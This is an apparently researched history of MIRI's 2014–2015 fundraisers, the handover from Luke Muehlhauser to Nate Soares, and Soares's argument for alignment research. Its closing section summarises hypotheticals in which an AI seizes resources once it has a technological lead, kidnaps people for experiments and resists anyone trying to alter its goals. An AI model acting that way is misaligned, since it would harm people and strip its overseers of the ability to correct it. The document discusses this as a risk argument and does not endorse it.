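# MIRI's 2014 and 2015 fundraisers and the handover from Luke Muehlhauser to Nate Soares

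## What was MIRI in 2014, and why did Muehlhauser hand it to Soares?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2014 and 2015 it did mathematical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. This problem is now usually called AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They intended to create a friendly, self-improving AI themselves, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Many of its supporters found it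 through Yudkowsky's writing on LessWrong, the website about rationality that he started in 2009.

Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November, narrowed the organisation to mathematical research. By early 2013 it had taken its present name, sold the Summit and moved its rationality training into a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. That April MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back on public outreach and turn to mathematics. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up the outreach with more prestige than MIRI had, and a mathematician can get interested in a clearly stated problem without believing anything in particular about the future of AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog. Donations paid for nearly all of this, and many of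 them came from two drives a year. The drives of 2014 were matching fundraisers, in which large donors pledge to add a dollar for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. MIRI's runway was how long it could keep operating on the money it held.

### The plan for 2014

In an April 2014 post in MIRI's *2013 in Review* series, Muehlhauser wrote that he aimed to raise $1.7 million between March 2014 and March 2015. He called this a "stretch" goal with a substantial probability of failure, and said he would spend more of his own time on fundraising than before.

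The $1.7 million goal was only slightly more than the gifts he listed for the previous twelve months, which add up to about $1.66 million. But $525,000 of that was a single donation from Jed McCaleb, the developer of the Ripple payment system, in Ripple's own currency. Without that donation, MIRI had to raise about 50% more than it had the year before. It wasn't obvious where the growth would come from. MIRI had asked its larger donors how they first heard of it, and 21 of the roughly 35 who answered had come through Yudkowsky's blog posts. People rarely gave unless they had already spent a long time around those ideas.

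In June, Muehlhauser's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) set three goals for MIRI's next six to twelve months: produce more "Friendly AI" research (MIRI's name for the work at the time), recruit more people to do it, and fundraise heavily to pay for both. He thought the past year had shown that MIRI was right to turn to mathematics. The university institutes were drawing attention to the general worry about AI, and AI researchers had begun to ask what their students could do about it and what was on the technical agenda, which MIRI was then writing.

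MIRI's week-long research workshops had produced results and found it two new researchers, but newcomers struggled to contribute because they needed tutorials and time with the problems before they could do cutting-edge work. Muehlhauser therefore proposed to keep research workshops mostly for veterans and to recruit new people through a written overview of the open problems, tutorials in several cities, funding for independently organised study groups under the name MIRIx, and perhaps cash prizes. To raise money, he wanted a full-time director of development. He had little hope of corporate sponsors because the work had so little near-term commercial relevance.

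### Two drives with matched money

On 6 May, before the plan appeared, MIRI raised about $110,000 through SV Gives, a one-day Silicon Valley giving event. It also received about $61,000 in prizes and matching money from sources that would not otherwise have given to it.

The summer drive ran until 15 August. MIRI (2014) named the three donors who put up the $200,000 match: Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype; Edwin Evans, whom MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes as a co-founder of Linc Global; and Rick Schwall. They matched other people's donations dollar for dollar until the $200,000 ran out. Matching gifts from donors' employers counted towards the total, and so did pledges to give monthly for six months. The 116 donors reached the cap, giving an average of about $1,700 each, and MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) put the total, including the match,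 at more than $400,000. MIRI also received over 850,000 units of Stellar, a cryptocurrency that McCaleb launched during the drive, but left them out of the total because their price was unstable.

That was a good result but no improvement on the year before, when MIRI (2013) also raised $400,000 in its summer drive, then the largest in its history. Evans, who provided some of the matching funds, was chairman of MIRI's board, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

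The winter drive, which closed on 10 January 2015, was half the size. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and a supporter since 2006, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. MIRI reached that cap with 83 donors, and Muehlhauser's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported a total of $200,000. The winter before, Thiel had offered up to $250,000, with a three-to-one rate to encourage people who had not yet given $5,000 (*MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge*, 2013). Muehlhauser said the 2014 drive was smaller because MIRI had raised more before December than in the previous year and because Thiel had pledged a further $150,000 with no conditions.

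The second reason bears on whether a match really doubles a gift. Thiel gave MIRI about $250,000 in both years. In the winter of 2014, only $100,000 of that depended on other people's donations, as Muehlhauser disclosed in a note to the announcement. Nobody published a similar note about the summer match. Tallinn and Evans had matched gifts to the institute together as early as the winter of 2010–11, and may well have given anyway. Muehlhauser also knew that many donors would want to know whether MIRI was a better use of their money than another charity. He did not argue the comparison in print, but invited them to phone him about it.

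### How the year came out

In the spring of 2015 Muehlhauser published MIRI's review of 2014. Contributions for the year came to $1,237,557, which matches the tax filing to within a dollar. That is 73% of the stretch goal, though the comparison is slightly inexact because the goal ran from March to March and the review covers the calendar year. He named the five largest sources, and subtracting their contributions from the total gives the amount from everyone else.

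| Source in 2014 | Approximate amount | Of which |
|---|---|---|
| Summer matching drive | $400,000 | $200,000 from Tallinn, Evans and Schwall |
| Winter matching drive | $200,000 | $100,000 from the Thiel Foundation |
| SV Gives | $175,000 | $63,000 in prizes and matching |
| Thiel Foundation, unconditional | $150,000 | |
| Jed McCaleb | $105,000 | all in Ripple |
| Everyone else | $208,000 | |

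The two drives brought in almost half the money. Five donors (Tallinn, Evans, Schwall, Thiel and McCaleb) supplied about 45% of it, so MIRI would have been hurt if one or two of them had stopped giving. One entry can be checked against an outside source. The copy of the 2014 tax return in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists a single noncash gift, worth $104,822, which fits McCaleb's donation of Ripple.

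Muehlhauser reported that MIRI now had four full-time technical researchers, up from one at the start of 2014. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined in April 2014 and Patrick LaVictoire in March 2015. The institute released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, compared with ten in 2013, seven of which were unusually short. Fourteen MIRIx groups were active around the world, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. MIRI itself held only one research workshop, to give its staff time to write up results and recruit.

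He nevertheless judged that both halves of the plan had fallen short. The research programme had grown less than he wanted, mostly because he had too few staff to launch new recruiting efforts. He said fundraising "fell far short" because he and his colleagues had decided, soon after setting the goal, to concentrate on recruiting instead, which he still thought was the right choice.

These explanations are somewhat hard to reconcile. Heavy fundraising was still one of the top three goals in the June plan, two months after he first announced the $1.7 million, so the change of priorities either came later than "shortly thereafter" or was left out of the published plan. Recruiting, which got the priority, also missed its target.

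The claim that money was not the main constraint does hold up. MIRI spent $947,787 in 2014, well below what donors gave, and ended the year with about $1.5 million in unrestricted net assets, enough for about nineteen months at that year's rate of spending. The missing $460,000 would have extended that period, but it is hard to see what research it would have funded, since MIRI lacked the staff to recruit researchers. Soares later said that in 2014 MIRI had even sent some prospective donors to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had a much larger funding gap.

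### The handover

On 6 May 2015, in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, starting on 1 June. He said he was leaving because he liked doing research. When the board asked him to become executive director in 2011, he had been reluctant to leave his research post, but he agreed because he thought accepting the job served MIRI's mission.

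Muehlhauser's move to GiveWell was slightly surprising, because in May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had published a long critique of the institute, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it to donors. Muehlhauser was then six months into the job, and two former employees had stolen about $118,000 from the institute in 2009. Timelines credits him with making the organisation more professional and repairing its reputation among donors. His move to GiveWell suggests that the critique had at least not ruined relations.

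Soares succeeded Muehlhauser with what Muehlhauser called "unanimous support from myself and the rest of the Board". Muehlhauser cited Soares's commitment, technical ability, work ethic, speed in picking up new skills, skill at working with others and communicating, and thinking about strategy. He did not list experience of running an institute, and Soares did not claim any. In *Introductions*, Soares mentioned a school-style robotics team, two volunteer theatres, an entrepreneurs' club and "a startup or two", and said this was his first professional leadership role.

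Soares was running MIRI fourteen months after joining its staff. In 2013 he was at Google, and he got through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for its December workshop. Muehlhauser (2014) wrote in *One medical expansion of MIRI* that at the workshop Soares showed he could contribute in several ways, including writing. MIRI offered him a job soon after. At a party in March 2014, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI had hired Soares and Fallenstein, and told the guests to mark the date as the moment MIRI began building its Friendly AI team. Over the next year Soares wrote a dozen papers, half of them as main author. Six were for the technical agenda, which MIRI prepared for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. He also compiled a study guide for newcomers, the kind of thing the June plan had called for.

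MIRI had failed to find enough researchers in 2014, and promoting Soares moved one of its four into management. In June Soares counted three people on the research team, with a fourth, Jessica Taylor, due in August. Muehlhauser acknowledged in his farewell that his departure would increase the need for both researchers and executives, and he asked for applicants. He promised to keep helping as an adviser and donor, and repeated the promise in the *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015).

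People outside MIRI can confirm at least the dates and names. The 2015 tax filing lists both men as executive director, and Muehlhauser's pay of $27,083 is five months' worth at $65,000 a year, which fits a departure at the end of May. Soares signed the 2014 return in October 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a partner organisation, also carried the news in *MIRI’s New Executive Director* (Krakovna, 2015), which praised Muehlhauser and welcomed Soares. But this was a note of congratulation from friends, with no reporting of its own.

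MIRI is the only source for the reasons for the change and for the claim that the board was unanimous. The board's membership is also a little unclear, because Muehlhauser wrote as a member but the 2014 return lists him only as executive director. Nobody has said whether the board considered other candidates. Muehlhauser did not connect his leaving with the missed goals of 2014, and there is no evidence that anyone pushed him out. His own explanation is probably true and probably covers most of why he left. It also fits what he did next, which was to work for years as a research analyst.

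### Soares takes questions

Soares took over on 1 June. Ten days later he spent three hours answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of MIRI's donors belonged to this group.

When one person asked what he would do differently, Soares said he expected to think much more about global coordination and interested academics, and much less about particular mathematical problems. For MIRI, the biggest shift would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He added that Muehlhauser would probably have done the same once the team had grown, and that he had opportunities Muehlhauser had lacked a year before. This is a fair description of the succession, since the plan of June 2014 carried on in easier conditions. MIRI's vocabulary was also becoming more academic. It had replaced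 "Friendly AI" with "AI alignment", a term that Soares recalled was suggested by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

On mistakes he was brief. The old Singularity Institute had made some obvious ones, he wrote, and he referred readers to Karnofsky's critique. Muehlhauser had tried to pass on the lessons:

- systematise, automate or outsource the busywork;
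- always attack the biggest constraint, where most people do everything that seems important enough;
- rely less on models you have built yourself and more on advice from people who have done something similar.

He said it remained to be seen whether he had really learned them. All of the mistakes date from before 2013. He did not mention the shortfalls that Muehlhauser had admitted only a couple of months earlier.

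Soares said MIRI's biggest success was its part in putting long-term AI risk "onto the world stage", which he called a pretty big one. Muehlhauser was more modest in his review. He wrote that public attention had increased massively in 2014, but mostly through the efforts of others: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, statements by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and the work of two new organisations, one of them FLI. Both accounts can be right if Soares meant the earlier years. Tallinn, who co-founded both organisations, has named MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk. Nobody can measure that influence, and it would never appear in a year's list of outreach activities.

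When several people asked about money, Soares said that MIRI was then short of talent, not funds. But if the summer's workshops led to a handful of hires, the runway would start to look "pretty short", and he thought money would probably be the constraint again by the end of the year. He also disputed the idea that small donors no longer mattered. He said people overestimated how many supporters were "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs in order to donate the income. Ten people giving as much as MIRI's most generous supporters of this kind would match the Thiel Foundation's annual donations. Based on Thiel's 2014 total, that means about $25,000 each.

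One question near the end was whether MIRI's research might turn out to be irrelevant, if mainstream researchers reached advanced AI by trial and error, or harmful, if its published ideas helped someone build a dangerous system. Soares agreed with part of the second worry. His example was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed. He wrote that a good formal theory of it would quite likely bring advanced AI closer. He would still rather have advanced AI arrive in ten years, with systems built on solid foundations, than in twenty, after "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

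Whether the research is worth speeding AI up depends on how bad the odds are without it. Soares believed that the default path led almost entirely to disaster. If so, speeding AI up mostly brings forward losses that were coming anyway, while the theory creates some chance of a good outcome. Someone who thinks the default odds are decent should find the trade much less attractive, because the lost decade would then have real value. Soares did not try to settle the disagreement about the odds in a forum comment. He had a fundraiser to prepare for July, the first without matching.

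Muehlhauser's research job turned into a long career at Coefficient Giving, the funder that began inside GiveWell as the Open Philanthropy Project. He now leads its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, according to his staff page, *Luke Muehlhauser*. Soares remained executive director for eight years, until June 2023, when MIRI promoted Malo Bourgon from chief operating officer to chief executive and gave Soares the new post of president.

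## How did the 2015 fundraisers work, and what did the money buy?

In the summer of 2015 MIRI had good reason to expect more money, because worrying about advanced AI had become respectable within about a year. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in mid-2014, fewer than five people worked full-time on AI alignment, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year*. Soares placed the turning point in January 2015, when Max Tegmark and FLI held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The attendees included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, researchers from Google DeepMind, and the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI, two of the field's main scientific bodies. Soares had expected to spend the conference answering objections to the idea of dangerous superintelligence, but he found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there was work to do.

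An open letter followed, with a list of research priorities that cited MIRI's papers extensively. Musk then gave $10 million for a grants programme that FLI ran, and the Open Philanthropy Project added $1.2 million (Soares, 2015).

MIRI's own share of the FLI grants was a modest $299,310, which Soares announced on 1 July in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*. Of this, $250,000 was for workshops and research over three years, and $49,310 was for AI Impacts, a project that uses empirical data to study how AI might develop and what it might do. MIRI researchers would also work on two grants that FLI gave to other people. Owain Evans at the Future of Humanity Institute got $227,212 to develop algorithms that learn what people want despite their irrationality, and Ramana Kumar at Cambridge got $36,750 to study self-reference in a theorem prover.

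The research grant was about $83,000 a year, less than a tenth of what MIRI had spent in 2014. But MIRI also had the last payments from the sale of the Singularity Summit and the rest of McCaleb's large 2013 gift. Together these were enough for a team of five researchers and a year's runway, so the summer fundraiser would determine how much faster MIRI could grow.

### Why Soares dropped the match

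Soares's own reasons for ending the matching drives were that most of MIRI's large donors were happy to give whether or not anyone matched them, and that matching draws attention to the dealings between large and small donors instead of to the projects. He also wrote that GiveWell and Ben Kuhn, a writer on effective altruism, doubted "the effectiveness of matching fundraisers".

GiveWell's argument had been slightly different. In *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving* (December 2011), it accepted that matching works and wrote that offering a match would bring its recommended charities more money. It refused to offer one because doing so would feel dishonest. Every large donor it could think of would give anyway, so it would be false to tell people they could double their gift. GiveWell called this illusory matching and guessed that it was the norm.

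It recognised two honest kinds of matching. In coordination matching, a funder pays part of the cost of a specific project on condition that others cover the rest. In influence matching, the funder really would withhold the money, and uses that threat to steer other people's giving. A dollar given under influence matching does bring in a second dollar, but GiveWell still advised donors to ignore such offers, because responding to them teaches funders to attach conditions to money they would otherwise give freely. In the comments, Guy Srinivasan, who had put up part of a match for the Singularity Institute, said he had made his condition credible by planning to spend any unmatched money on partying. He admitted that this felt somewhat like extortion, and GiveWell agreed.

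Kuhn asked the practical question. In January 2015 Kuhn reviewed seven field experiments and estimated that a match raises donations by about 20%, with high uncertainty. He had major doubts about the methods of all but two:

- Karlan and List wrote to 50,000 past donors to a liberal political nonprofit. People who were offered a match were 22% more likely to give, though their gifts were no larger, and the whole effect came from Republican-leaning states.
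- Eckel and Grossman wrote to 15,000 prospective donors to a Lutheran charity in Minnesota. The match persuaded no more people to give, but the gifts were 42% larger.

More generous matching ratios seemed to add little. J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports the same result from the Karlan and List experiment. If that holds for MIRI's donors, Thiel's three-to-one offer in the winter of 2013 probably achieved little more than an ordinary match would have.

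Thiel's next pledge is the best available test of Soares's claim about large donors. In MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014), part of Thiel's money depended on other donors giving $100,000, which they did. Kuhn's estimate implies that they would have given about $83,000 without the match, so it raised roughly $17,000 more from them. That was the match's whole effect if Thiel would have given his $100,000 regardless, but the match raised an extra $117,000 if he would otherwise have withheld it. Because MIRI reached the cap, nobody found out which was true. Kuhn's figure is also only a rough guide, since most of the experiments used impersonal mailings and MIRI's donors tended to know the organisation well.

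Conditions like Thiel's are hard for outsiders to check. When GiveWell began arranging its own matches in 2020, it looked at the matching donors' past giving and asked them to confirm that they would not otherwise have made the gift. The blogger jefftk objected in *GiveWell Donation Matching* that this still relied on the donor's word.

Thiel stopped supporting MIRI in 2015, the year the matching ended. MIRI's published accounts give no reason for his leaving, and the end of matching may not explain it, since more than half of the money he had just given was not part of any match. The other large donors seem to have behaved as Soares predicted. He told the Effective Altruism Forum that those who would normally have supplied matching funds were giving to the fundraiser itself.

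### Five targets

Instead of using the donation match, MIRI (2015) described what it would do at five funding levels and let donors decide which level it reached. The fundraiser ran from mid-July to the end of August.

| Target | MIRI's name for it | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continued growth | One to three researchers beyond the five already employed or due to start |
| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | A core team of about ten, and side projects such as hiring one or two type theorists |
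| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | A "research steward" to recruit top mathematicians worldwide, more competitive job offers, specialists in relevant mathematics |
| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | Conferences, retreats, programming tournaments, better equipment, a longer runway |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | New research groups attacking alignment from very different angles |

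MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) explained the second row. Soares thought ten researchers was about the most MIRI could reach in the near term without a major increase in recruiting. The type theorists, specialists in a field between mathematics and computer science, would build tools for studying programs that reason about similar programs. MIRI could then work on the problem in code instead of with equations on whiteboards, as it had until then. The same money would start a visiting scholar programme, with MIRI paying professors' summer salaries.

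The top target was much vaguer. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!*, which Soares posted on LessWrong as So8res (2015), a reader named Wei Dai asked what the second research team would do. Soares answered that MIRI hadn't decided. One candidate was Paul Christiano's idea of reducing the alignment problem to reliable predictions about human behaviour, and another was to choose projects that would excite AI or security professionals. Dai replied that neural networks looked likely to become the first general AI. He wanted a team to study what happens when such a system becomes very powerful without exactly sharing human values.

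Dai was right about neural networks. MIRI did add a second research agenda, on machine learning, in 2016, without raising close to $6 million.

### The case for giving at once

Soares also argued that donors shouldn't wait. In a post that MIRI shared on LessWrong, he wrote that he would very likely take $10 million now over $20 million in five years. That amounts to a steep discount of about 15% a year on later donations.

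He argued that big funders might well enter the field within five years, perhaps including the US National Science Foundation, so later donations would matter less. He also argued that researchers had not yet agreed on how to approach alignment, so a group that grew in 2015 could influence the methods of the whole field, but by 2018 others might have settled them. He was particularly worried that the new interest would go entirely into short-term problems such as making driverless cars safer.

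One reader questioned whether MIRI really needed the money, summing up the appeal as having enough to run and enough to grow, but not enough to grow even faster. Someone on MIRI's side replied that the summary was right, though Soares had not used the word "need". The same reader asked whether MIRI was getting a significant chunk of Musk's money and, if so, why Soares hadn't mentioned it. The reply gave the size of the FLI grants and pointed to the earlier post announcing them.

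Another reader, who had just given $100, was considering giving more but felt unable to judge MIRI's research. The research would be easier to trust once mainstream AI researchers were involved, but Soares had argued that a donation would do less good by then. I don't think Soares had an answer to this, and there may not be one, since donors who want to give early have to rely on their own judgement.

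His first prediction came true, at least for MIRI, which received so much money in 2020 and 2021 that it ran no fundraiser for the next several years.

### The summer result

MIRI passed its first target with four weeks left and its second with about a week left. On the morning of 31 August, MIRI (2015) put the total at $543,373. MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* reported a final total of $631,957 from 263 donors, so nearly $89,000 arrived at the very end. A small correction raised the total to $632,011, or 42% of the third target.

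The gifts announced on LessWrong ranged from $10 to $25,000. The largest came from a user called iceman, whose employer added $6,000. Muehlhauser, who had promised to remain a donor, gave $300. A user called DeevGrape, who had already given about $15,000, offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001, saying MIRI was otherwise unlikely to get the money soon. Five people took up the offer. MIRI later credited much of the drive's success to a large increase in the number of people who gave between $5,000 and $50,000.

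### The winter drive

For its December fundraiser, MIRI (2015) planned around a budget of $1,825,000 a year, nearly double its 2014 spending. Existing research staff and contractors would cost $700,000, new researchers $150,000, and administrative staff, including Soares, $475,000. Office rent and other business costs would come to $250,000, and workshops, retreats and other research events to another $250,000. FLI grants would cover only about $100,000 of the total.

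The drive had four targets. With $150,000 MIRI could hold steady. With $450,000 it could be much more confident of sustaining its growth, and might skip the next summer's fundraiser. With $1 million it would recruit harder and take on new projects. $6 million would again pay for "a new MIRI".

The winter drive raised $328,148, more than twice the first target and 73% of the second. In its review of the year, MIRI said the drive "went well", which is fair by the standard of earlier winters. But by the drive's own targets, donors had given enough for MIRI to hold steady and not quite enough for the growth it was planning.

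### How much better was 2015?

The 2014 totals include matching money, and the 2015 totals include gifts from the large donors who would otherwise have supplied it. A fair comparison therefore counts the matching money. Leaving it out would make it look as though the amount raised had more than tripled from 2014 to 2015.

| | 2014 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer drive | $400,000 | $632,011 | +58% |
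| Winter drive | $200,000 | $328,148 | +64% |
| Both drives | $600,000 | $960,159 | +60% |
| Both drives, plus Thiel's unconditional $150,000 | $750,000 | $960,159 | +28% |
| All contributions in the year | $1,237,557 | $1,584,109 | +28% |

The fourth row matters because Thiel pledged his unconditional $150,000 alongside the winter match, and a gift like that would have counted towards the drive under the 2015 rules. With it included, the drives grew no faster than MIRI's total income.

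The summer drive drew 263 donors in 2015, up from 116 in 2014, not counting the three who funded the 2014 match. The average gift, counting those three, fell from about $3,400 to $2,400.

Malo Bourgon called the new format a success in his review of the year. The drives did succeed, but it's hard to credit the format, since MIRI dropped matching just as its subject became famous, and a matching drive might have done as well that summer.

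For the year as a whole, Malo Bourgon (2016) attributed the growth to new funders. He named an anonymous donor who gave $219,000 in a single gift, FLI, which gave $166,943, and Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that grew out of the poker world, which brought in at least $137,023 together with the Effective Altruism Foundation. These add up to about $523,000, more than the year's total increase of $347,000, so contributions from everyone else fell. Thiel gave $250,000 less than in 2014, and McCaleb up to $105,000 less. The remaining supporters gave perhaps 20% more.

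The growth was healthy, but it wasn't a secure basis for the new budget. The $219,000 was a one-time gift, and FLI's payments were due to drop to about $80,000 a year. Even MIRI's record 2015 income was $241,000 less than it planned to spend.

### What the money bought

The second summer target had promised funds for about ten core researchers. MIRI ended the year with six, up from three.

On the last day of the summer drive, Soares announced three hires: Andrew Critch, a Berkeley mathematics PhD who had worked as an algorithmic trader; Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad; and Scott Garrabrant, who was finishing a mathematics PhD at UCLA. Bárász delayed his start and had not joined by mid-2016. When the drive launched, MIRI said it already had the money for Jessica Taylor, who joined in August, and for another researcher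 starting on 1 September, the day Critch started. Garrabrant was therefore the only full-time researcher in 2015 whose post clearly depended on the drive.

The money made a bigger difference to people outside the core team. After the summer fundraiser, MIRI began paying its research associates, who worked from other institutions and had mostly been volunteers. Six of them, plus Garrabrant before MIRI hired him, made significant contributions under this arrangement. MIRI also took on three interns, hired an office manager and got a larger office.

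Bourgon went back over five operational goals from the summer and reported how each stood in mid-2016.

| Goal | Where it stood |
|---|---|
| About ten core researchers | Six at the end of 2015; MIRI then slowed hiring to train the new staff |
| One or two full-time type theorists | None; an intern was on the project, and MIRI was advertising the job |
| Summer visits by professors | Replaced by a three-week colloquium series with more than fifty researchers |
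| Independent review of the research | Under way |
| Papers in elite venues | "Moderate (but not great) progress" |

The colloquium was arguably better than the original plan because it brought in far more people. The lack of a type theorist must have disappointed at least one LessWrong user, who had given $540 specifically to help reach that goal.

The shortfall in researchers also weakens Soares's argument for giving immediately. Donors had given enough to reach the level that he said would pay for a team of ten, but MIRI still couldn't find and train researchers fast enough to build one. It probably could not have put $10 million to good use in 2015, except by saving most of it.

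### Later drives

In 2016 MIRI asked for $750,000 and raised $589,248 from 251 donors. Gifts in November and December made up the difference, MIRI reported.

Outsiders soon began matching donations to MIRI again. In 2017 MIRI joined nine other groups in a $1 million matching challenge that Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley and Dan Smith set up (MIRI, 2017). A year later Smith and three other professional poker players offered to match up to $200,000 in gifts to MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving (MIRI, 2018).

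After 2019, MIRI held no fundraiser until December 2025. By then it had turned from technical research to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence, and wanted an international agreement to halt the race to build it. The 2025 fundraiser combined MIRI's two earlier formats, targets and matching (MIRI, 2025). It had a target of $6 million and a stretch target of $10 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI told donors it would receive that grant only to the extent that they matched it. If the fund would really have withheld the rest, this was what GiveWell calls influence matching. Donors gave $1.8 million, enough to secure the whole grant, so again nobody learned what would have happened to unmatched money.

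With the match, the drive raised $3.4 million, which was 57% of its target and the most MIRI had ever raised in one fundraiser. Roughly fifty people gave about $5,000 or more, including Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall, who had helped fund the 2014 match. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported later donations, outside the drive, of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

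## How did Soares argue that MIRI's work was needed?

Soares made the case in two posts for the summer 2015 fundraiser. In *Four Background Claims*, he argued that smarter-than-human AI will matter enormously and could easily go badly. In *MIRI's Approach*, he argued that a sensible way to prepare was to work on mathematical problems that nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power. The second argument is much more contentious, and a reader can accept all four claims and still reject it.

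### The four claims

Soares began by arguing that humans have general intelligence, the ability to solve problems in very different domains. People master subjects that their ancestors never encountered, so he found it implausible that the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules, a view he attributed in some versions to Robin Hanson. If that view were right, computers would keep improving at chess or driving without ever becoming general, because there would be no general ability to acquire. Part of human general intelligence also evolved in the few million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor, so Soares thought engineers might need only a fairly short list of key insights to reproduce it.

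He then claimed that machines could become much more intelligent than any human, and answered three objections:

- Brains do something that no computer can. Soares replied that brains are physical systems, and that computers can probably reproduce the behaviour of any physical system in principle. If brains have something extra, such as conscious experience, it matters here only if machines can't solve problems without it.
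- The algorithms are so complicated that people will need many centuries to work them out. Soares replied that the genus *Homo* is only 2.8 million years old, which is too little time for evolution to have added anything extremely complicated.
- Humans are already close to the physical limit. Soares found this as unlikely as birds being the fastest possible fliers. Physics seems to allow a simulated brain to run thousands of times faster than a real one, and he doubted that waiting for the results of experiments would cancel out the advantage.

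The evolutionary reply is the weakest. It shows at most that the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence is small, and doesn't show how hard it is to build the intelligence of a chimpanzee. Soares saw this gap and pointed to dolphins, whose fairly intelligent behaviour suggests that the building blocks of intelligence go back to the mouse-sized ancestor dolphins share with humans. A sceptic would then have to believe that building even the intelligence of a mouse will take centuries, which Soares found hard to accept given the progress in AI.

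Soares said his most uncertain claim was that highly intelligent AI systems would shape the future. A critic could say that no machine will ever out-compete humanity as a whole, so it will have to trade and cooperate. Soares agreed that an AI system would start that way, and that one built to collect stamps would probably begin by earning money to buy some. But he argued that a selfish actor trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking things, and that a system with a large enough technological lead could take them. In his extreme case, the system builds nanomachines that turn all the matter they can reach, including people, into stamps.

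Soares thought it was clear that a system could get such a lead. The side with better technology has often won human conflicts, people coordinate slowly and poorly, and software can copy and improve itself. These are good reasons to think a decisive lead is possible, but they don't make it likely, especially if several equally capable systems appear at about the same time. The claim doesn't require a single winner, though, because AI systems will still shape the future if they make most of the important decisions in a competitive economy.

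Finally, Soares claimed that such systems won't be beneficial by default. He accepted that a smarter machine would understand human values better, but not that it would therefore act on them. An optimist might expect it to, because humans have become more peaceful and tolerant as they have become smarter. But a machine that chooses actions by ranking the futures it predicts will use the same ranking to decide whether to change its goals. If its programmers told it to eliminate cancer, it will adopt kinder goals only if it predicts less cancer as a result. The shortest path to that goal might involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tried to alter the machine. "Computers do exactly what you programmed them to do", he wrote, so anyone who wants compassion has to program it in.

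These four claims form one argument: general intelligence exists, machines could have far more of it than people do, such machines would have an immense impact, and that impact won't be good unless someone does extra work to ensure it. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the doubts compound. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, would give the whole argument about a 41% chance, which is still high enough to worry about.

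Soares said little about timing. He thought human-level AI would probably arrive within a century, and superintelligence perhaps in the next few decades. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled that when he joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, people there summarised the hypotheses they were investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Soares argued for "big" and "bad", left "soon" open, and touched on "fast" only when he wrote that a system might gain its advantage quickly. This is a gap in a fundraising post, because research in 2015 is far less urgent if the danger is a century away. He also concluded that superintelligence would go either extremely well or extremely badly, though his four claims don't rule out something in between.

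### Choosing the problems

None of this shows that MIRI could help. In the second post, Soares first narrowed the task with two assumptions. The first was that MIRI would study software written from scratch rather than emulations of human brains. He expected someone to work out the brain's algorithms and implement them in ordinary software before anyone completed an emulation, though he thought it quite plausible that the first superintelligence would arrive some other way. The second was that MIRI would focus almost entirely on technical research. He granted that AI safety is partly a problem of global coordination, since a safe design is useless if nobody builds it, but he left that work to others.

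To find problems, MIRI's researchers asked themselves a question. "What would we still be unable to solve", Soares wrote, "even if the challenge were far simpler?" They then kept only the problems that passed three filters:

- tractable: mathematicians can do productive work on the problem today;
- uncrowded: ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it;
- critical: people have to solve it themselves before they can safely hand such work to a machine, because an unreliable reasoner is a poor designer of reliable ones.

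Soares expected few objections to the filters. He wrote that the controversial part was the claim that the question leads to problems whose solutions will make AI safer, whatever its design turns out to be.

### The diamond machine

His main example was a computer the size of Jupiter, with an internet connection and some robotic factories and laboratories. Its owner wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and doesn't care how the computer gets the carbon or what it takes apart. Soares argued that nobody would know how to program the computer to do this, even though the example removes two of the usual difficulties, the shortage of computing power and the subtlety of human values.

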